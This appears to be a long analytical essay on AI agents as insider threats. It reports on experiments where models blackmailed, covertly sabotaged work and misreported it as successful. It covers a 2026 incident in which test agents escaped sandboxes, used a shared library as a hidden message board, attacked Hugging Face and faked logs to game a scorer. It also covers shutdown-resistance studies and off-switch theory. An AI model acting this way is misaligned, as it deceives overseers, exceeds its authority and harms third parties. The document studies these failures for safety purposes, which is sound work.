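In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on whether models would betray an employer. The researchers placed models from several companies as agents in fictional workplaces and gave them opportunities for blackmail, corporate espionage and actions that could lead to a death. In the best-known scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The highest rate of blackmail was 96%, for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4, according to a summary by the company that the website xskill reposted.

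A rate like that is weak evidence of how often an agent would blackmail someone in a real office, because the researchers designed the situations to tempt the models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues now think the blackmail was largely due to gaps in safety training (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, so it had not taught the models how to behave when they could act using tools. They think the model treated an unfamiliar, dramatic situation as a story to continue, and many of the stories it had learned from are about treacherous machines. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because dramatic situations that nobody anticipated in training also arise in real offices.

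Kutasov and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour out by fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, but the average rate of misconduct across three scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though the user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice.

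Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. But a good score on a familiar test may not mean much, as the Y-12 exercises showed. Anthropic trained two models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real behaviour, according to company documentation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The scores of later models are better evidence because Anthropic did not train them on those scenarios, although their training data may have included accounts of the original study.

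A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), looked for new failures. In one scenario, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory learns that its team is about to run an experiment it has already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these, it made the experiment ineffective and reported that everything had gone well. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs, and ten other models never did in 200 runs between them. Interfering openly was much more common. Each of the 11 models other than Gemini sometimes blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team, from 2 of 20 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Opus 4.6.

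These agents acted on their own view of what was right, which screening for loyalty would miss. Like Ivins, as Bunn and Sagan interpret his case, they were not serving an enemy. Lynch and colleagues warn that their figures should not be used to rank the models, because they developed the scenario by trying it on a few of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### When the second guard is a copy of the first

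Suppose each of two employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying their employer. If the betrayals are independent, the chance that both employees betray is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If instead the second betrays in a tenth of the cases in which the first does, the chance is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. Each employee is as trustworthy as before, so an employer who vetted them one at a time would not notice the difference.

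Failures among people are never completely independent, since two guards may share a grievance or a kidnapper may threaten both their families. But people usually have different histories, debts and friends. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they share any bad habit they got from training, and a forged message that deceives one will probably deceive the other. If the second copy failed every time the first did, it would add no protection, and the chance of both failing would be back to 1 in 1,000. Real copies are unlikely to fail together every time, because a model's answers vary by chance and a copy reviewing another's work has different instructions.

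The results of Lynch and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If someone picked one of their 12 models at random and ran it twice, the chance of covert sabotage in both runs would be about 1 in 40. If they picked two different models at random and ran each once, it would be about 1 in 2,400. The exact ratio means little, because the figures come from one contrived scenario and nearly all of the difference is due to Gemini 3.1 Pro. But using two different models is likely to make sabotage in both runs less common wherever one model commits sabotage much more often than the others.

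Choosing a reviewer from a different developer should therefore help, but not as much as the multiplication suggests. The open interventions came from models made by six companies, so the same situation prompted unauthorised action in models from different developers. Agents can also influence each other. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and experimenters have seen models try to protect other models from deletion. For the most dangerous actions, a safer second "person" is a human or a simple program that enforces a fixed limit, because neither is likely to fail for the same reason as the model.

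### What an employer can do to an AI agent and not to a person

Copying makes AI agents harder to supervise but much easier to test. Lynch and colleagues presented every model they tested with the same temptation 20 times, with no memory of the earlier trials, which no employer could do with a person. Bunn and Sagan say that realistic tests of insider protection are very difficult because they may put the testers at risk, and because staff who know about a test behave differently. Testing agents in a simulated office removes the danger to people.

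It does not fully remove the second difficulty. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but these are too few runs to show whether suspecting a test affected how often it did so.

An employer can also record everything an agent does. The anthrax investigation took more than 600,000 hours of work and 10,000 interviews, much of it to establish who had been where. With a complete log of an agent's commands, investigators can trace what it did in minutes, provided the agent cannot alter the log. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. In one run, Gemini wrote that cancelling the experiment would alert the team and that it should intervene subtly. Any monitor reading this text would have caught the plan. Lynch and colleagues are cautious about such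 text because it may not reflect what actually drives the model's behavior.

Direct questions helped as well. Gemini's routine summary omitted the sabotage, but Gemini disclosed it when the fictional project leader asked whether anyone had made changes missing from the summary. An employer could ask every agent such questions after every task, which human staff would not tolerate. A model that was better at lying might not disclose the sabotage even when asked.

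Finally, researchers can inspect all of a model's weights and calculations while it works, which nobody can do with an employee's thoughts. They can so far interpret only part of what they see, so such inspection supplements the tests and logs but doesn't replace them.

### Gorillas and institutions

All of these controls assume that the people in charge can still understand what they find. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes what might happen if they can't. He compares our position to that of gorillas, which are much stronger than people but less intelligent, and whose survival now depends on what people decide. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their own future alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. He does not think losing control is inevitable, and argues for designing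 machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to defer to them.

One reply is that people routinely control others who are cleverer than they are. A company's directors may not understand its engineers' work, and few ministers could follow the physics behind the weapons they are responsible for. They manage because they control the money, the buildings and the police, and because they can hire other experts to check the work. Gorillas had none of these advantages over humans, whereas people design AI systems, test them before release and keep them on computers that people own.

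This reply is convincing for AI agents about as capable as a very good employee. It is less convincing for far more capable systems, because all the evidence for it comes from people, whose abilities differ within a fairly narrow range. The directors can find another engineer who understands even a brilliant engineer's work, and a conspiracy of brilliant engineers still has to recruit its members one at a time. If only another AI can check an AI's work, the directors depend on the checker being honest, and the calculation about copies applies to the checker too. Hanssen was no cleverer than the rest of the FBI, but he got past its controls because he knew how they worked.

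### Legal duties for AI agents

An AI agent is not currently a legal person, and a court can neither fine nor imprison it, so responsibility falls on the people and companies behind it. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should impose duties on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights, and that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law even when a user orders them to. One of their reasons is that a corrupt official has always needed the help of other people, any of whom might refuse, and perfectly obedient agents would remove that obstacle. Since punishment would do little to deter an agent, developers would have to train agents to follow the law, and agents would have to be checked before anyone put them in sensitive positions.

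In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein instead suggest letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring certain claims in court, so that they would have something to lose from conflict with people. Deterrence of humans relies partly on this assumption, but it would hold only for an AI system that cared about keeping what it owned. The proposal would also give resources to systems that people might later need to stop.

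A duty to obey the law is attractive, but current models do not apply the law consistently. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 work on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. In one run, the model sent 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, left the $35,000 out of a reply to a suspicious investor, and removed it from the accounts when the founder asked. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite board minutes. In another run, it refused to send the figure. In a third, it sent the figure, later leaked its findings to the lawyer, and warned investors after the founder told it to stop.

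Legislators would therefore have to decide whether an agent should only refuse to take part in a crime or should also report it. Refusal seems the better duty to start with, because a person can do any work that an agent wrongly refuses. If an agent wrongly accuses its employer of fraud, the accusation may do serious damage before anybody checks the facts.

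## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers have since published detailed accounts, which make it possible to trace this containment failure much as investigators traced the leak at Pirbright.

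### The test and its barriers

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and proves it has exploited that weakness by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block hacking requests in its products, to measure the most its models could do. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offers to customers, and an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

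OpenAI (2026) at first called the test environment "highly isolated". Each agent worked in its own sandbox without a direct internet connection. But programming often requires ready-made software, so the agents could request it from an internal library. The library ran on Artifactory, a commercial product that fetched the software from the internet.

This library was a weak point because it had a connection to the outside, so an agent that gained control of it could get out too. All the agents also shared it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, but that Artifactory does not hide one user's activity from the rest. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.) There was therefore no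 barrier between the agents, although there was one between them and the internet, with flaws that nobody knew about.

### Two months of warnings

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the trouble began during training. On 8 May an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the library and failed, but left a file there. Four days later another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the library as a message board. By 26 May some agents had used the library to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time.

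On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the library as a message board and as a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the library, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the library offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and reported one of them to the manufacturer. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

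People at OpenAI therefore knew most of the important facts before the attack. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet realise that the agents were coordinating, or why that mattered. Bunn and Sagan found the same pattern in cases involving human insiders, whose colleagues had often seen the warning signs.

Rebuilding the library also did not change what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained the internal model during the weeks when the message board was available, and on 8 July its agents found a new way to leave each other messages.

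### The attack of 11–13 July

Agents regained access to the internet on the same day. On 10 July, one agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts, which somebody had left exposed online, and posted them for the others. Early on 11 July, agents found a weakness in how Hugging Face processes the datasets that users upload, and hundreds of them dropped other projects to exploit it. They had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers less than 13 hours after they first ran commands on a single machine. They ran their own code on 41 production machines and copied four private code repositories.

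According to the timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but thought it would help the group, so using a second agent to guard the first would have been a poor safeguard here.

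Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others, which human conspirators rarely do. A few coordinators assigned work to the rest. Recruiters looked for agents with little working time left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might produce useful information for the others.

### What the agents were after

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, and OpenAI said the same in July. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

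Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated judge to examine their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They hoped that data at Hugging Face would help them deceive this judge.

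As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a judge, and the agents could have passed the test just by submitting the flags.

Their interpretation is better supported than the earlier one, because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from traces of the attack. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and could not question the main model. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential information, although they say they disclose every removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI's August report still describes the attack as an attempt to obtain solutions.

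On either account, the agents left the sandbox to get a high score, so giving agents an impossible task is a safety problem. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack as their tasks got harder and as they reasoned for longer. Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, an agent received credit for copying the answer from a program it was supposed to reconstruct. OpenAI's review found that agents probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often during one of the training runs that produced the internal model.

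The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, although the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless OpenAI keeps another record that the agents could not reach.

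### Who noticed, and how long it took

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of AI models that sort through its security alerts. It could have noticed sooner, because several of its systems had raised signals that nobody combined while the attack was under way, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. OpenAI had switched off similar safeguards for the agents that carried out the attack.

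On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own research systems, and within six hours it began to stop the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised it was responsible.

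OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team had detected the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but it needed Hugging Face's help to connect that attack to the one on Hugging Face.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet through the library (26 May) | OpenAI begins stopping the test (19 July) | 54 days |
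| Staff link an alert to the message board (27 June) | OpenAI begins stopping the test (19 July) | 22 days |
| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face (11 July) | Hugging Face cuts off access (13 July) | Just over 2 days |
| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face (11 July) | OpenAI receives the alert that starts its investigation (19 July) | 8 days |
| OpenAI receives that alert (19 July) | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack (20 July) | 1 day |
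| OpenAI connects its agents with the attack (20 July) | OpenAI shuts down the last version it had missed (29 July) | 9 days |

The last row is surprising because hosted models should be the easiest kind to switch off. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the internal model's family was shut down, and they had locked away the weights. They then found another saved version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is now developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task.

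Besides stopping the agents, responders had to clean up what they had left in the library. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model had used material left there by earlier agents to regain administrator control of the library. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the library that had served as the message board. They eventually removed the library from the research environment.

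A person or program reading what the agents wrote would probably have helped more than any other missing control. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called this kind of monitoring "101" in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had monitored its internal coding agents this way but had done much less for research tests. It says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, which is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating.

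But an alert had already reached OpenAI's staff in June, and they let the test run, so a change in the rules may matter more than the new monitors. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop a test to those who want to continue it.

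### Other disclosed cases

Anthropic had similar incidents, though it attributes them to mistakes in setting up its tests. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during evaluations, with the first break-in in April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. If a test is connected to the real world by mistake, an agent may reach real targets without having to break out. The Hugging Face attack is therefore stronger evidence that a model will work to get past a barrier, but the absence of a barrier in these cases does not reduce the harm to the organisations.

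The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. A misconfigured test may give an agent the opportunity to take such an action, but the agent still has to take it, so these actions should be attributed mainly to the agents' choices. About 92% of the runs had no unsanctioned actions, which is reassuring for a single run but much less so for a developer that launches tens of thousands.

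Companies have also disclosed cases at Meta and Google that involved the testing firm Irregular, and another case involved the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said the incidents involving Irregular and the UK institute were separate from the Hugging Face attack. The problem therefore extends beyond one library at one company.

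Misconfiguration and an agent's choice can also combine. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error made by people to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Hugging Face attack also involved both. OpenAI has found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in the same test when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. This preliminary result comes from the company itself and from a test designed after the event, but it suggests that much of what looks like an agent's choice depends on how people set it up.

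### What the companies stopped

OpenAI had already suspended access to one model before it learned of the Hugging Face incident. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, reports that the model was trained for long tasks and that during limited internal use it failed in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI used these failures to design new tests.

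On 25 July, after the attack, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model responsible and of models derived from it. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. *Pacing our model development* states that OpenAI's other research, training and products continued. The company restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

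The second pause, after the September incident, was broader. OpenAI stopped nearly all training, testing and internal use involving tools for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI has since ended this pause too, resuming training and internal use on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

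OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of its own agents try to break out. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate, more than two months after the company had begun to strengthen its defences. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they used and says that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting them. That does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says that it has repaired every such flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs.

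Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Holding back a release protects customers, but the Hugging Face attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The decision that matters for that kind of danger is whether to run the model at all, even in a test.

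These pauses show that a leading developer can stop valuable work quickly, but they were short. Each company decided for itself when its precautions were good enough to start again, whereas the biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 waited for a meeting of their whole field.

### How fast other industries must report

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the harm done there, and told the public a day later. Its technical report followed after 37 days. This is quick by the standards of most industries. The delay came earlier, when OpenAI knew that agents had broken through its barriers but did not yet know that they had harmed anyone.

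Operators of nuclear power plants have to report at that earlier stage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires them to report a declared emergency within one hour. They have eight hours to report that one of a plant's principal safety barriers is seriously degraded, even if no radiation has escaped, and must normally follow up with a written report within 60 days. The new US policy on dangerous pathogen research similarly allows 24 hours to report an experiment that unexpectedly meets its definition of such research.

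The closest equivalent to a degraded barrier was the discovery on 5 July that agents controlled the library. OpenAI informed the library's manufacturer the next day. But it first disclosed the agents' secret message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That was a month after the discovery and ten weeks after an OpenAI team had first seen such messages. Anthropic's earliest breach dates from April, and the company disclosed it on 30 July. As a result of its review of past activity, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Some may have had agents in their systems for weeks without knowing.

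An eight-hour reporting rule might have prevented the attack. A regulator who learned on 5 July that agents had taken over part of their test environment could have asked why the tests were to resume on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The rule would not have helped with events that OpenAI had failed to notice and so could not report.

Copying the nuclear rule would also require a clear threshold. A reactor has a few well-defined barriers, but AI agents probe the limits of their environment so often that reports of every attempt would bury the serious ones. A workable rule could start with successful attempts, requiring a developer to report whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, gained administrator control of a system outside its task, or entered somebody else's computer. OpenAI's agents had done the first by 26 May and the second by 26 June.

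## Whether a model lets itself be switched off

OpenAI staff stopped the company's agents in July 2026 by ending the runs from outside, which did not require the agents' agreement. But agents had already taken over OpenAI's internal library, and an agent that took over the machines it runs on could interfere with a shutdown. Long before anyone could test for such interference, theorists were asking whether an agent would attempt it.

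### Why a machine might avoid shutdown

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist being switched off, even if it does not fear death, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is "dead". Staying on is then an instrumental goal, one that helps the system reach another goal. Sceptics replied that a machine would have no reason to resist unless somebody programmed it to protect itself.

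The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks Omohundro's argument proves less than its supporters need. A system may have several goals, and one of them, such as respecting what people want, could outweigh the advantage of staying on. Supporters also use the argument to claim that people could not stop an AI system about to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. But such a catastrophe would ruin a great many goals, so a system with those goals would have a reason to accept shutdown in that case.

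These are fair objections to treating resistance as inevitable, but they assume the system has the right goals in the right proportions, which developers do not yet know how to guarantee.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what would give a machine a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. Russell was one of the four researchers. In their model, a robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to a human. The robot is trying to do what is good for the human but is unsure what U is. It has three options:

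- It can act at once and bypass the human. This is worth the average value of U, written E[U].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the switch. A human who judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U,0)].

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to U being +10 and 0.4 to U being −20. The expected value of acting is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, compared with 0 for switching off. Deferring to the human has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

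Deferring to a human who never errs can't be worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The robot benefits from the switch because the human's decision gives it new information about whether the action is good.

But humans make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly one time in five, a good action goes ahead 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. Deferring is still the best option, with a value of 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2.

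Now suppose the robot is certain that U is +10. Because the human would mistakenly stop a good action one time in five, deferring is worth only 8. Acting is worth 10, so the robot no longer defers.

With these payoffs, the robot does better by acting alone once it is more than about 89% sure that the action is good. If the human errs only one time in 20, that threshold rises to about 97%. The incentive to defer therefore depends on how unsure the robot is about the action and how much it trusts the human's judgment. A machine that became much more capable than its supervisors might be less unsure and trust them less, which would weaken its incentive to defer.

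Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They advise designers to build machines with realistic uncertainty about what people want. Adding more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes a machine easier to stop but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the machine can choose between.

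Their calculations with fallible humans assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that humans err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes both assumptions and finds that, for any beliefs the robot holds and any kind of mistake the human makes, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

### Wrong beliefs and private information

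The game also assumes that the robot's uncertainty is well founded. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) argues that if a designer makes a mistake in the machine's starting beliefs, the machine may ignore an order to stop. CIRL is the broader theory behind the game, in which a machine learns what a person wants by observing them.

Suppose the true odds are still 60 to 40, but a design error has left the robot certain that U is +10. It acts alone and expects to gain 10, but the true average is −2, and deferring would have been worth 3.2. Pressing the switch would not correct the robot, because the robot would attribute the press to human error. This is a serious objection, because people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake.

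Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn about U from those instead, and then decide for itself. A related objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that a machine has no more reason to consult people once it has learned everything it can from them.

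*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) allows the human and the robot to know different things. Suppose the robot can see whether U is +10 or −20, while the human knows only the odds and the robot cannot show what it has seen. A rational human would stop every proposal, since the average is −2, so always deferring would be worth 0. If the robot instead acts whenever it sees +10 and switches itself off whenever it sees −20, the average is 6. Even a well-meaning robot with a perfectly rational supervisor therefore has a reason to bypass the switch. Letting the robot explain itself would help, but the human would then have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

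### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it accepts correction, as designers want it to. Thorstad lists their four requirements: the system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops.

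Soares and colleagues looked for a way to change a machine's goals so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they could get was a machine that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. This is a weak safeguard, because an indifferent machine has no reason to repair a broken switch. The robot in the off-switch game has a reason to repair it, but only while it is unsure what the human wants.

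The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) defined the shutdown problem as designing an agent that meets three requirements. It should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proved that, under six assumptions about its preferences, an agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it expects to do better with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it expects to do better after shutdown. Most useful agents would presumably try to prevent the pressing.

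An agent that always did what people wanted would also shut down when they wanted it to. But *The shutdown problem*, an online version of Thornley's argument, warns that developers may fail to build such an agent and would find it hard to tell whether they had succeeded. Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between running for a shorter or longer time and care only about how well they do in whatever time they have.

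Thorstad answers with the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to finish its task but prefer to stop once told to. Thornley's theorem does not apply to some agents of this kind, because it assumes that the agent cares only about the results and does not mind having tampered with its button. Training might produce an agent that does mind. Thorstad also warns that the technical solutions proposed so far would make systems perform considerably worse.

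The theory therefore leaves open how a trained model will behave, because nobody knows which of its assumptions the training will satisfy.

### Palisade's experiments

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave each model a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a message that the computer would shut down. It could let this happen, or sabotage the shutdown and finish the problems.

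OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it. Three models still did so after being explicitly told to allow shutdown, all of them OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. One of these, codex-mini, prevented shutdown in 47% of runs despite instructions to allow it even if the task was unfinished. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied once they were told to allow shutdown. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction.

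Palisade also warned models that they would "never run again" if the computer shut down, and every model it tested this way resisted more often. The researchers think the models probably treated such an unrealistic warning as fiction, so the resistance may not be the self-preservation it resembles.

One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the models might be behaving as if somebody were still grading them, because developers train them by rewarding them for completing tasks. The reader rewrote the instructions so that a model would earn its points by allowing the shutdown. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. Adding a warning much like Palisade's made almost no difference. The reader had tuned the wording on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the result for o3 is the most informative of the three.

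Schlatter and colleagues later tested 13 models on the same kind of task. Thorstad reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when given no instruction about it. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when it was told that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else.

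By then, one model accounted for most of the resistance that continued despite an instruction. Thorstad takes the results for the other 12 models largely as evidence against widespread resistance. They are at least evidence that a clear instruction usually works on this task.

### Confusion or self-preservation

Models in these experiments were told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that this conflict explained most of the resistance. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how they rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version.

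| What the model was told | Episodes in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| To comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| That complying matters more than the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |

The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including the model's attempts to save its answers or hand them in early. The 7% therefore does not mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of shutdowns.

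The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. In another version, the order to shut down came after the model had submitted its answers, so nothing conflicted with the order. All three models complied every time.

Palisade had already replied to this kind of objection in its July report. Critics had blamed its first results on conflicting instructions, so it tried four wordings that put shutdown ahead of the task, and OpenAI's models still often resisted. Google DeepMind then tried Palisade's wordings in its version of the test and confirmed that they were less effective than DeepMind's own.

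Google DeepMind has the better explanation of the cause. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted shutdown both when it learned that it would be wiped and after it had finished its work, but these models resisted in neither case. Palisade's practical concern remains, though. An operator who tells a model to allow shutdown even if the task is unfinished has been clear by ordinary standards, and should not have to search for a wording that works. The Google DeepMind team partly accepts this, and regards the results as a warning about accidents caused by misunderstood instructions, but only weak evidence that models pursue aims of their own.

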